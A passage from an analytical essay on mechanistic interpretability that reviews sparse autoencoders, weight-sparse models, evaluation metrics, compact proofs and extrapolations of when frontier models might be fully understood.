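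However, the curve compares models of different sizes from one project, so it doesn't show progress over time. The researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The 20 tasks are simple enough for small models, so a better score wouldn't show that the method works on more complicated behaviour. The researchers hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, from 2020, and to look for patterns that recur in frontier models.

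The researchers have also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one beside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel and translated the change back, a four-layer dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other kind of quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers call these results preliminary and suggest training bridged models on narrow subjects such as deception, which would take less compute than covering everything a frontier model does.

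The follow-up study *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) moved from circuits to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, 99.9% of the parameters count as interpretable before anyone has examined a nonzero weight (own arithmetic). The share of nonzero weights that can be explained is therefore more informative than the share of all weights.

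### Building concepts into the model

The company Guide Labs trains models to represent labelled concepts from the start. Its *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports results for two families of models and for Steerling-8B, a larger model the company used to test its forecasts. All the figures are the company's own.

Its staff label the training data with a fixed library of more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the output, a special module splits the model's internal vector into three parts:

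h = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The last step is linear, so Guide Labs can calculate exactly how much each part contributes to a prediction. It measures how accurately the module detects concepts, how separate the known and discovered parts are, how much of the prediction passes through concepts, and how well each concept's effect on the output matches its human label. It fits each measure m to training compute C with the formula m = e ± A × C^(−β), where e is the value the measure approaches as compute grows.

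All four measures improved with compute. For Steerling-8B, three came close to the forecasts from smaller models and the fourth was better than predicted. The fits to compute alone explained 49–75% of the variation among models. Treating model size and the amount of data separately raised this to 62–94%.

This tries to forecast interpretability more directly than a chart of model sizes does, but the four measures concern the module at the end of the network. A clean split of the vector there doesn't explain how the earlier layers computed it. The labelled library is also small compared with Amodei's guess of a billion features in even a small model, although the module can learn more concepts of its own.

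### How much of a current model the 2026 methods cover

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a coverage figure for only one layer of Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another, shortened copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. Across three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance, and Opus 4.6 scored lower than the two Haiku models throughout training.

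These figures resemble the 65% that Templeton and colleagues reported as a minimum for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, but the layers and methods differ, so the similarity doesn't show that progress has stalled. The new descriptions also contain many false details about the input text, though their general themes are more reliable. Anthropic used the method to investigate Opus 4.6 before its release. In one case, it helped the team find faulty training data that had made early versions reply in the wrong language.

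The method for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens, covers more layers but only one kind of content. For layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h_ℓ

over 1,000 prompts and many positions. J_ℓ is a matrix that estimates how a small change in the activation h_ℓ would affect the final layer, now or later in the text. Multiplying an activation by it and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. In one example, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared while Sonnet was counting to five, although neither was in the prompt or the answer.

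The researchers report that the readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, that the basic method can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that most of the model's features lie outside the set it identifies. They describe the lens as an approximate and incomplete view of even that set. Neither the Opus figure nor these limits can be converted into a share of everything the model computes.

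### How fast the target grows

Newer models are already much larger than the open models for which Goodfire trained dictionaries. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3 and 1.6 trillion for a DeepSeek model. Kimi K3 is thus 2.8 times the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, and the DeepSeek model is 2.4 times the size of R1 (own arithmetic).

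Training compute has probably grown faster still. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a frontier model would use 16 to 25 times as much training compute as one from two years earlier (own arithmetic). The rate may have changed since 2024, and outsiders can't easily check because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the compute used to train their current models.

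At that rate, the 100- to 1,000-fold extra compute that weight sparsity requires equals about three to five years of growth. A company that spent a full frontier budget on a weight-sparse model would get roughly the ability of a dense model from three to five years earlier (own arithmetic). This assumes that the compute ratio stays the same at scales far beyond those Gao and colleagues tested, and it ignores improvements in how companies train dense models, which would widen the gap.

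## Does a better score mean better understanding?

A dictionary can reach a perfect reconstruction score without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues imagine an infinitely large dictionary with a latent for every possible activation. This dictionary would be no more than a lookup table, but it would reconstruct every activation perfectly and be as sparse as possible, because it would need only one active latent at a time.

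Nobody could build a dictionary that works purely as a lookup table, with one latent per vector. Even for random vectors with 100 dimensions, getting the unexplained variance down to 0.1 this way would take roughly 10^50 latents (own arithmetic). But a real dictionary could work partly like a lookup table, and you couldn't tell from its reconstruction score.

### Structure in the data or in the model

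In the 2023 comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq imagined a model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers for properties such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers alone. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe".

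The drawing layers, however, contain no concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, even if its training data included no unicorns. A researcher who explained the network in terms of animals would not expect that.

Bushnaq argues that the variables a good algorithm uses tend to combine freely. Temperature and volume are useful for describing a gas partly because they can occur in any combination. Sparse dictionaries favour entries that are rarely active together, so they may describe regularities in the data instead of the quantities the model calculates with.

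A commenter called nostalgebraist replied that a language model, unlike the drawing network, can do a huge number of tasks but does roughly one at a time. Giving every quantity in every task its own variable would take far more dimensions than the model has. Most combinations of these variables would also be meaningless, such as an animal's height together with the mood of a Latin verb. The variables can therefore be dense within a task and still sparse across all text. A limited dictionary size also favors learning fifty attributes over a thousand animals, because that leaves room for all the other tasks.

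This defence gets weaker as dictionaries grow. If there were 1,000 tasks like animal drawing, fifty attributes for each would take 50,000 latents, and a thousand specific cases for each would take a million (own arithmetic). OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 would have room for either. A limit of 32 active latents would also rule out using all fifty attributes at once. So a larger dictionary could reconstruct activations better while matching the model's own variables less closely, though the thought experiment can't show how often this happens in real models.

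*Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post from February 2026, describes how that might happen. Its example is a network that sorts twenty images of red or blue eggs and cubes. Someone could describe its activations with two variables (colour and shape), with four types of object, or with one feature for each image. As a sparse autoencoder gets wider, it might move from the first description to the second and then to the third, where it would reconstruct the activations perfectly.

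The post's author used to share Bushnaq's objection but now thinks the four object types can still be useful. If the network behaves consistently within each type, a researcher can test four cases instead of every possible image. The author concedes that an explanation built on the wrong variables will probably generalise differently from the network. This is a serious problem for complete understanding, because people most need the explanation in situations they haven't tested. According to the post, the only features researchers can definitely call a network's true building blocks come from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

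### Networks that have learned nothing

Sam Marks, another researcher in the 2023 discussion, suggested testing Bushnaq's worry on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so any sensible features a dictionary finds must come from the text. He and two collaborators had already tried this on Pythia-70m, a small open model. Most of the latents activated on over 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single token. When the team kept the trained token vectors and randomised everything else, they also found latents that responded to groups of related words, such as "make", "makes" and "making". The dictionaries for the fully trained network looked much better than those for either randomised version.

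Automated scores were less discriminating than Marks's team. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomised versions and with a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

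A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples. The latent's score measured how well a model could use that explanation to judge whether the tokens highlighted in other passages activated the latent. The scores for trained and randomised networks were often similar, especially in the larger models, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction scores showed much the same pattern.

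One possible reason is that language is already sparse, since most concepts are absent from most sentences. If the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the sparse list z has not, so a dictionary can find z even though W was never trained. In toy experiments, random layers with nonlinear steps sometimes seemed to make the structure even sparser. Heap and colleagues don't know which of these effects matters more in full-size models.

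Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average scores didn't show. Latents in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, while those in the randomised networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They therefore don't claim that dictionaries learn nothing from trained models. They also cite earlier work on chess, in which dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The evidence mainly casts doubt on the scores, which could rise without researchers knowing any more about what the model has learned.

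### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They made 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at once, to match the data.

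When all the features were equally common, three of the four sparse autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them recovered only 3 of the 3,200. A feature counted as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The fourth design, TopK, which OpenAI used to extract features from GPT-4, recovered 99.9% of them.

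In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If they were exactly the most common, those TopK recovered would account for about 99% of all feature activity in the data, and those the other designs recovered would account for 50% to 59% (own arithmetic).

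The researchers then turned to real activations, mainly from the middle of Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. They compared ordinary dictionaries with three handicapped versions. One had latent directions fixed at random values, and another had directions that could move only a limited distance from a random start. In the third, the encoder's weights were random, so chance largely determined which text activated each latent. Some of the results were:

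| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near a random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, 160 active latents | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Recognising a concept from one latent, 225 active (chance is 0.50) | 0.70 | Not given | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others, 160 or more active | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 (160 active) |

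The most damaging result comes from the concept test, in which a dictionary with random directions did as well as a trained one. The researchers suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained dictionaries in general, but this relies heavily on the version whose directions could move. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. At that limit, it can still have a similarity of about 0.6 with any direction that training favours, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions (own arithmetic), so this version could learn a great deal. The dictionaries with fully random directions did clearly worse at reconstruction and at changing facts, and even they had trained encoders. The researchers describe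 their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### Scoring the explanation itself

None of these reconstruction scores requires anyone to understand a latent. Gao and colleagues tried to include that step by asking how well GPT-2 small would perform if it could use only what their explanations captured. The test works as follows:

- A program collects text that activates a latent and shortens each example to the smallest ending that still does so.
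- It checks which tokens in that ending can be replaced, and turns the result into a pattern of tokens with wildcards.
- The pattern predicts when the latent will be active on new text. The researchers multiply the predictions by a constant to match the latent's real strength as closely as possible.
- The decoder turns the predicted values into an activation, which goes back into the model at layer 8 in place of the real one.

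The resulting loss was lower than the loss from explaining only bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens). Larger and sparser dictionaries did better. This test is stricter than substituting the reconstruction, because a latent helps only if its explanation predicts its activations.

Bigrams are a weak baseline, though, and the explanations were patterns of tokens, not statements about meaning. Gao and colleagues wanted to test explanations in ordinary English, but checking whether they were too broad took too much computation. One earlier explanation was too broad because it described a feature as responding to "stop", when the feature actually responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop".

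Common automated tests can easily miss such mistakes. Korznikov and colleagues based their interpretability score on 50 passages that activated a latent and 50 random ones that didn't. Suppose that "stop" appears in one passage in 10,000 and the latent activates in one in 200,000, only on "don't stop". If the latent were explained as activating on "stop", 95% of the predicted activations in ordinary text would be false alarms. But the 50 random passages would contain only 0.005 false alarms on average, so the explanation would score nearly 100% (own arithmetic).

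Different measures of quality can also favour different dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that when more latents were active, token patterns explained each latent less well. But known concepts became easier to find in single latents, up to a point, and deleting a latent affected fewer of the model's predictions. A forecaster could therefore get a rising or a falling curve from the same design change, depending on the measure.

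Causal scrubbing, the swapping test that Leo Gao suggests for circuits, checks a claim about a mechanism rather than a description of a latent. For example, if an attention head only does induction, it should work just as well when its inputs are replaced with inputs from other texts that match in the details induction uses. Researchers make this swap and measure how much of the head's contribution to performance remains.

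Well-known explanations can do poorly on such tests. In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant guessed that code for strict induction would recover 10% to 20% of what induction heads contribute, and another said this fitted their causal scrubbing results. The best example offered was a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of repeating certain earlier words. Researchers had an explanation that accounted for 77% of its effect across ordinary text, but a more specific account of what the head responds to explained only 30% to 40%. These are scores for individual heads in small models.

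A correct explanation can still get a low score. Replacing an activation can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and this may account for some of the lost performance. One participant suggested retraining the rest of the model around the explanation to allow for this. Another doubted that the problem was large and saw no reason to rule out that the explanation was missing something important.

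### Shorter proofs as evidence of understanding

Compact proofs penalise lookup tables directly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes turning an explanation E into a program V(θ, E), where θ is the model's weights. The program returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. A good explanation should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy, with a proof that takes little computation to check.

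Researchers can prove how accurate a model is without understanding it, by running it on every input. If they check only half the inputs and all those answers are right, they have proved an accuracy of at least 50%. A mechanistic explanation should let them prove a higher accuracy with the same amount of work. A dictionary with a separate latent for every activation wouldn't help, because they would still have to check every case.

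In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this on a network that takes a few numbers and outputs the largest, using one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that running every input takes about a minute and a half with four numbers, but would take something like the time it took to train GPT-4 with twenty.

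To avoid this, Gross and colleagues limited the work and grouped the inputs into cases, for example by the largest number, the second-largest and the number in the position where the model answers. With an assumed vocabulary of 50 numbers, this gives at most 125,000 cases, compared with 6.25 million sequences of four numbers and about 10^34 sequences of twenty (own arithmetic). The grouping works only if the researcher knows which details of the input affect the answer. Gross and colleagues found that proofs using more knowledge of the mechanism were shorter, and that they could use the strength of the guarantee to grade how faithful an explanation was.

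The main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger models is noise. Many small errors in a network roughly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up in the same direction. With 10,000 unrelated errors of equal size, the worst case is 100 times the typical total (own arithmetic). Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to accept guarantees for typical cases instead. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that retrain networks to remove some of the noise, and that he had found no fundamental barrier to scaling. The proofs published so far cover a far simpler task than anything people use a chatbot for, and the researchers say the proofs led to no new kind of insight into the network.

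### Does the explained part outperform a weaker model?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a test for large models in the 2023 dialogue. The test measures a model's loss when it runs on an explanation, then finds how much training compute would normally produce that loss. If a much weaker model would do just as well, the explanation may have captured only what the weaker model had also learned. OpenAI's compute-equivalent score makes a similar comparison for dictionary reconstructions, but it doesn't require the latents to be understandable.

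Greenblatt roughly estimates that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text would perform no better than GPT-3.5. The percentage is measured from the performance of a very simple model that predicts each word from its overall frequency or from the word before it. For example, if the simple model has a loss of 7.0, the strong model 2.0 and its predecessor 2.1, the predecessor covers 98% of the gap. An explanation that covers 90% has a loss of 2.5, which is worse than the predecessor's (own arithmetic, invented losses). Such an explanation could omit everything that makes the newer model more capable, including whatever makes it more dangerous.

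Another participant objected that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better at everything, so an average over all text may be the wrong measure. Greenblatt suggested choosing a task with a big gap between the models instead, such as interview-level programming problems from the APPS benchmark, on which he put GPT-4 at 50% and GPT-3.5 at 20%. An explanation that solved 40% of the problems would retain 80% of GPT-4's score and would have to contain something GPT-3.5 lacks.

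He warned that retaining 80% of a task score is much harder than retaining 80% of the loss on web text. One wrong token can make a program fail, whereas a loss score averages over many easy tokens. If a solution has 100 tokens that must all be right, and the explanation introduces a 1% chance of error at each, only 37% of the solutions that would have worked still work. To keep 80% of them, the chance of error per token has to be about 0.2% (own arithmetic, assuming independent errors).

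Researchers also disagree about what a high share of explained loss would prove. Some think it would be a good measure of progress, because reaching it on real text with explanations people can follow would require learning a lot about the model. They also say that even 100% wouldn't prove that anyone understood the model. Others argue that 99.9%, checked with something like causal scrubbing, would probably cover almost everything interesting that the model learned from its training data. The remaining 0.1% could still be crucial, and a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger, might have no effect on the loss for ordinary text.

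The two positions are closer than they seem. Under both, explained loss is useful evidence only if people can follow the explanation, and common reconstruction scores don't measure whether they can.

### Usefulness as a test

If sparse autoencoders find a model's real concepts, they should help with practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests or false statements. Korznikov and colleagues cite negative results from 2025, including Google DeepMind's, in which sparse autoencoders underperformed on such tasks. They also cite studies in which sparse autoencoders generalised poorly from one task to another.

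A fair test has to compare dictionaries with simpler tools, usually a linear probe, which is a classifier trained directly on the model's activations using labelled examples. Greenblatt asked in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* why people who only need a rough detector for some concept wouldn't train a probe instead.

Marks answered that labelled examples sometimes can't separate the concept from a lookalike. Suppose a model has one feature for "this statement is true" and another for "people believe this statement". If the two agree on every example people can label, nobody can tell from the labels which one a probe has learned. A researcher who could see the features separately might notice that one depends on reasoning about other people.

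He pointed to an image classifier that had learned to rely on misleading cues in photographs of birds. Researchers worked out roughly which attention heads handled texture, location and so on, and removed the ones most likely to cause the problem. The classifier then generalised as they wanted, although they couldn't fully explain any of those heads. Greenblatt suspected that the task was easy enough to do even with a large part of the model removed. He also expected that a search for truth in a language model might find 30,000 features that all looked somewhat like it, with no clear way to choose among them.

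A dictionary could describe a model correctly and still make a worse detector than a classifier built for the job, so poor results on practical tasks don't prove that the dictionary is wrong. Success wouldn't prove that the description is correct either, since dictionaries with random directions did as well as trained ones in Korznikov and colleagues' concept test.

### Whether models can be compressed into explanations

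Better metrics would not help if models had no short explanation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has argued that models may resist compression into explanations that people can follow. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in the 2023 comments that to recover 99% of the loss on even one piece of behaviour, researchers had to include so much of the model that the explanation was no longer sparse. He guessed that this happened because the models themselves were messy, and that it would persist with better methods.

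John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, expected the opposite. He thought that the methods were still primitive, and that in many sciences a small set of variables has turned out to determine most of an outcome. He wanted researchers to keep studying whatever an explanation leaves out until they reach 99%. Shah replied that people had tried this with existing methods and it wasn't enough. He was still optimistic about interpretability because he doubted that useful applications needed 99%. That answers the objection for practical tools, but complete understanding needs something like 99%.

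Compact proofs could eventually make this disagreement measurable, since they show how much shorter than brute force an explanation can be. Early results are mixed even for the network that picks the largest number. Gross and colleagues shortened much of the proof, but they couldn't significantly shorten the part about what the attention head writes to the output, given the tokens it attends to.

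## What happens when the curves are extended to a date?

Extending the readings for one layer of GPT-4 gives 99% explained variance in about 2033, in about 2059 or never, depending on the curve fitted to them (own arithmetic). No one will be able to check those dates for a long time. The size of the largest dictionary also once followed a clear trend, and enough time has passed to compare that trend's predictions with what happened.

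### A trend that failed within a year

The largest dictionary in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on 5 October 2023, had 131,072 latents, or 256 for each of the subject model's 512 neurons. On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet with 33,554,432 latents, 256 times as many. The largest dictionary therefore doubled in size eight times in 229 days, or about once every 29 days (own arithmetic).

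Anyone who extended that trend in May 2024 would have expected a billion latents by October 2024, about 61 billion by late March 2025 and a trillion by July 2025 (own arithmetic). On 27 March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku with up to 30 million features, so the forecast for that month was too high by a factor of about 2,000.

Part of the forecast's error comes from comparing different objects. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet described one layer, whereas the 30 million features for Haiku were spread over all its layers in a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature also has more weights. A latent in a sparse autoencoder has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, but a transcoder feature needs a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. In the 17-layer transcoder for Anthropic's small research model, that averages nine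 decoder vectors per feature, which gives each feature about five times as many weights as an autoencoder latent of the same width. If Haiku's transcoder had the same ratio, its 30 million features would have as many weights as 150 million latents, and the forecast would still be about 400 times too high (own arithmetic).

The rest of the miss arose because the early trend mostly measured how fast one team raised its budget. A team chooses the number of latents before training starts. Templeton and colleagues say that scaling sparse autoencoders had been a major priority for Anthropic's interpretability team since the 2023 paper. The team went from a one-layer toy model to a commercial one, a jump it could make only once. In a post about its need for more engineers, Anthropic (2024) called the commercial model "several orders of magnitude larger".

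Continuing at the same pace would have required far more compute. Training compute scales with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. If the tokens needed for convergence grow as n^0.65, as OpenAI found for GPT-4, then compute grows as n^1.65. A billion latents would take about 270 times as much compute as 34 million, and a trillion about 24 million times as much (own arithmetic). On the trend, the number of latents would have grown from 34 million to a billion in less than five months and to a trillion in 14 months.

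Templeton and colleagues did not expect to reach completeness that way. They thought they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in Sonnet. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had taken, which they called untenable without significantly more efficient algorithms.

The extra latents were also less useful than their number suggests, since only 12 million of the 34 million were alive. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 came out a few weeks later with half as many latents, but Gao and colleagues report that only 7% were dead, which leaves about 15 million live ones (own arithmetic). Over those weeks, growth in total size stalled while the number of live latents kept rising.

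Some later projects covered more layers with smaller dictionaries. The largest dictionaries He and colleagues trained on Qwen3-1.7B in 2026 have about 65,000 latents each, half as many as Anthropic's largest in 2023. But they cover three places in each of 28 layers, for a total of about 5.5 million latents at each level of sparsity (own arithmetic). The team used 14 GPUs, covered only the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, and describes full suites for large models as still highly resource-intensive. The project shows that not every team is still trying to build the biggest dictionary, though it doesn't show what a large AI company could train.

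A forecast based on compute gives much later dates than the original trend. If compute for dictionaries grew fivefold a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for frontier training runs, and compute is proportional to n^1.65, dictionaries would grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from OpenAI's 16 million latents in 2024, they would reach a billion in 2028 and a trillion in 2035. If the training tokens had to grow in proportion to the dictionary, the dates would be 2029 and 2038 (own arithmetic). These dates are for one layer. Covering 100 layers would take 100 times the compute, which would add only about three years if budgets kept growing fivefold a year.

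### Three curves through the same two points

OpenAI's fit for GPT-4 gives unexplained variance of 0.307 at C = 10^−7 and 0.237 at C = 10^−5, where C is again the dictionary's compute as a share of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Suppose that a forecaster knew only these two values. With x as the number of tenfold increases in compute beyond 10^−5, these three curves pass through both:

- Straight line: 0.237 − 0.0348x
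- Power law without a floor: 0.237 × 10^(−0.0558x)
- Published fit: 0.09 + 0.147 × 10^(−0.084x)

A tenfold increase takes 1.43 years at fivefold growth a year. The table shows how many tenfold increases and years each curve takes to reach a given level of unexplained variance (own calculations).

| Unexplained variance | Straight line | Power law without a floor | Published fit |
|---|---|---|---|
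| 15% | 2.5 increases, 3.6 years | 3.6 increases, 5.1 years | 4.6 increases, 6.6 years |
| 10% | 3.9 increases, 5.6 years | 6.7 increases, 9.6 years | 13.9 increases, 20 years |
| 5% | 5.4 increases, 7.7 years | 12.1 increases, 17 years | Never |
| 1% | 6.5 increases, 9.3 years | 24.6 increases, 35 years | Never |

Counting from 2024, the bottom row gives 2033 and 2059. With fourfold growth, the 9 years become 11 and the 35 become 41. The choice of curve affects the date far more than the growth rate does, most of all at the demanding thresholds that complete understanding would require. At 15%, the three forecasts are only three years apart.

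The straight line is the easiest to reject because it eventually predicts negative error, which is impossible. It reaches zero about five months after it reaches 1%. But a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve well, so a forecaster who looked only at recent progress might not notice the problem.

More data would not quickly settle whether there is a floor. At ten times the compute of the last reading, the power law without a floor predicts 0.209 and the published fit predicts 0.211. At a thousand times, they predict 0.161 and 0.172. If compute grew fivefold a year, the curves would take about four years to differ by one percentage point (own arithmetic).

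The curves are further apart for dictionaries trained with less compute. At C = 10^−9, the power law drawn through the two later points gives 0.397 and the published fit gives 0.409. Gao and colleagues had results from the low-compute end of the range when they found that a constant term improved the fit. But they also say that the smallest dictionaries depart from the trend, so the results that would best distinguish the curves are among the least reliable.

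Even when a curve does level off, early readings determine its final level poorly. Take three readings y₁, y₂ and y₃ at equally spaced values of log compute. If the error above the floor follows a power law, the floor is

floor = (y₁y₃ − y₂²) ÷ (y₁ + y₃ − 2y₂)

The published fit gives 0.4093, 0.3069 and 0.2373 at C = 10^−9, 10^−7 and 10^−5, and from these values the formula recovers the fit's floor of 0.09. The floor would rise to 0.13 if the last reading were 0.2423 and fall to 0.03 if it were 0.2323. A reading of 0.230 would remove the floor (own arithmetic). A measurement error of less than one percentage point can thus change a forecast from permanent failure to eventual success. Gao and colleagues fitted more than three dictionaries, so their estimate should be steadier, but it still depends heavily on the last readings.

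The years in the table also assume that compute budgets keep growing at the same rate. Fivefold annual growth for 9.3 years multiplies a budget by about 3.4 million, so the dictionary at the end of the straight line would take about 34 times as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. For the power law without a floor, the dictionary would take about 4 × 10^19 times as much compute as that pretraining (own arithmetic). The 2059 date is therefore of little use as a forecast and mainly shows that 1% is out of reach on this curve.

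### When the subject model grows too

All those dates are for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year over the 9.3 years of the straight-line projection, the frontier model at the end would have used about 3.4 million times as much compute as the one at the start (own arithmetic).

To forecast understanding of the current frontier model, C has to be the dictionary's compute as a share of that model's own pretraining compute. If dictionary compute grows by a factor g_D each year and frontier training compute by g_F, then after t years

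C = C₀ × (g_D ÷ g_F)^t

If the two grow equally fast, C stays the same. Researchers would train larger dictionaries every year, but the newest model's score would not improve.

The next table starts from C = 10^−5, where unexplained variance is 0.24, and assumes that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. It also assumes that each new model follows the same curve as GPT-4 when compute is expressed as a share of that model's pretraining compute (own arithmetic).

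| Yearly growth in dictionary compute | C after five years | Unexplained variance after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 × 10^−7 | 0.27 |
| 5-fold | 1 × 10^−5 | 0.24 |
| 10-fold | 3 × 10^−4 | 0.20 |
| 25-fold | 3 × 10^−2 | 0.16 |

With tenfold growth, C would double every year, and a tenfold increase in C would take 3.3 years instead of 1.43. The straight line would then reach 1% after about 22 years, and the power law without a floor would reach it after about 82 (own arithmetic). In the last row, a dictionary for one layer would take 3% of the compute used to pretrain the model. A company might use that much compute for one layer, but separate dictionaries for 100 layers would take three times the compute used to pretrain the model.

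Assuming that every model follows GPT-4's curve is probably too favourable, because OpenAI found worse scaling exponents for larger subject models. On the other hand, developers can make a model more capable through better data or training methods, without more pretraining compute. Nobody has measured whether such a model would be harder to explain, and the formula has no term for it.

Researchers could also try to fully explain an older model instead of the newest one, so that the target stays fixed. A complete account of GPT-4 would be a great scientific result, but it would help with later models only to the extent that they share GPT-4's features and mechanisms.

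### A single coverage figure has no slope

In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. This is a single data point, so a forecaster who wants a trend has to assume a second. If coverage was zero when *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in October 2023, a straight line reaches 100% in August 2029. Starting from zero in May 2024, when Anthropic published its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, gives October 2027 (own arithmetic). Both starting points are defensible, but they are assumptions rather than measurements of coverage.

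An S-shaped curve is more realistic for a percentage, since the last few prompts will probably be the hardest. On a logistic curve, the usual version, the odds of a satisfying explanation grow by a constant factor each year. The odds are now 1 to 3, and reaching 99% coverage, or odds of 99 to 1, would take 8.2 doublings. That is about 8 years if the odds double every year and about 25 if they double every three years (own arithmetic). No published figure helps to choose between those rates.

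Ameisen and colleagues found that the larger the transcoders they trained, the more often the replacement model chose the same next token as the original. But next-token agreement doesn't measure coverage, and converting a trend in the number of features into a trend over years requires a guess about budgets.

### What automation has made cheaper

All these extrapolations assume that interpretability research will continue roughly as it has so far. AI systems could change that by doing much of the reading and testing themselves. Templeton and colleagues expected the number of features and circuits to be a problem even if researchers solved all the others, and they named automated interpretability as one useful tool.

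Labelling features is already cheap. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from five passages that activated it and the tokens it made more or less likely, and then to sort the features into groups. This cost about $0.60 for a graph with 585 features, or a tenth of a cent per feature. At that price, describing the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder would cost about $30,000, and describing a trillion features would cost about $1 billion (own arithmetic). Even the larger sum would be much less of an obstacle than training a dictionary with a trillion latents.

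Label quality is a bigger problem, especially since automated scores often fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tries to improve the labels by having an AI agent propose competing explanations and test them on prompts designed to tell them apart. In a second loop, an agent writes sets of prompts and searches for features that separate them. The paper reports better explanations than a single attempt produces, both for Google's Gemma 2 models and for neurons in weight-sparse transformers. This approach addresses vague or overly broad labels, but it cannot label a feature that the dictionary never learned.

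Patel and colleagues aimed mainly at the slow manual step in reading attribution graphs, in which a researcher spends one to two hours grouping related features. Their program gives the language model the 50 most influential features and asks it to form and name groups. It then adds the remaining features in batches of 50 and makes a final pass to merge or drop groups. They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated, all for Google's small Gemma-2-2B model:

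| Test | Human groups | Automated groups, top 50 features | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out the one feature in ten that belongs to a group | 67% | 81% | 22% |
| Picking out the text that activates a group | 82% | 82% | 55% |

The advantage on the first test may be partly circular, because a language model formed the groups from written descriptions and another language model then matched descriptions to groups. On the second test, which uses real text, the two kinds of group did equally well.

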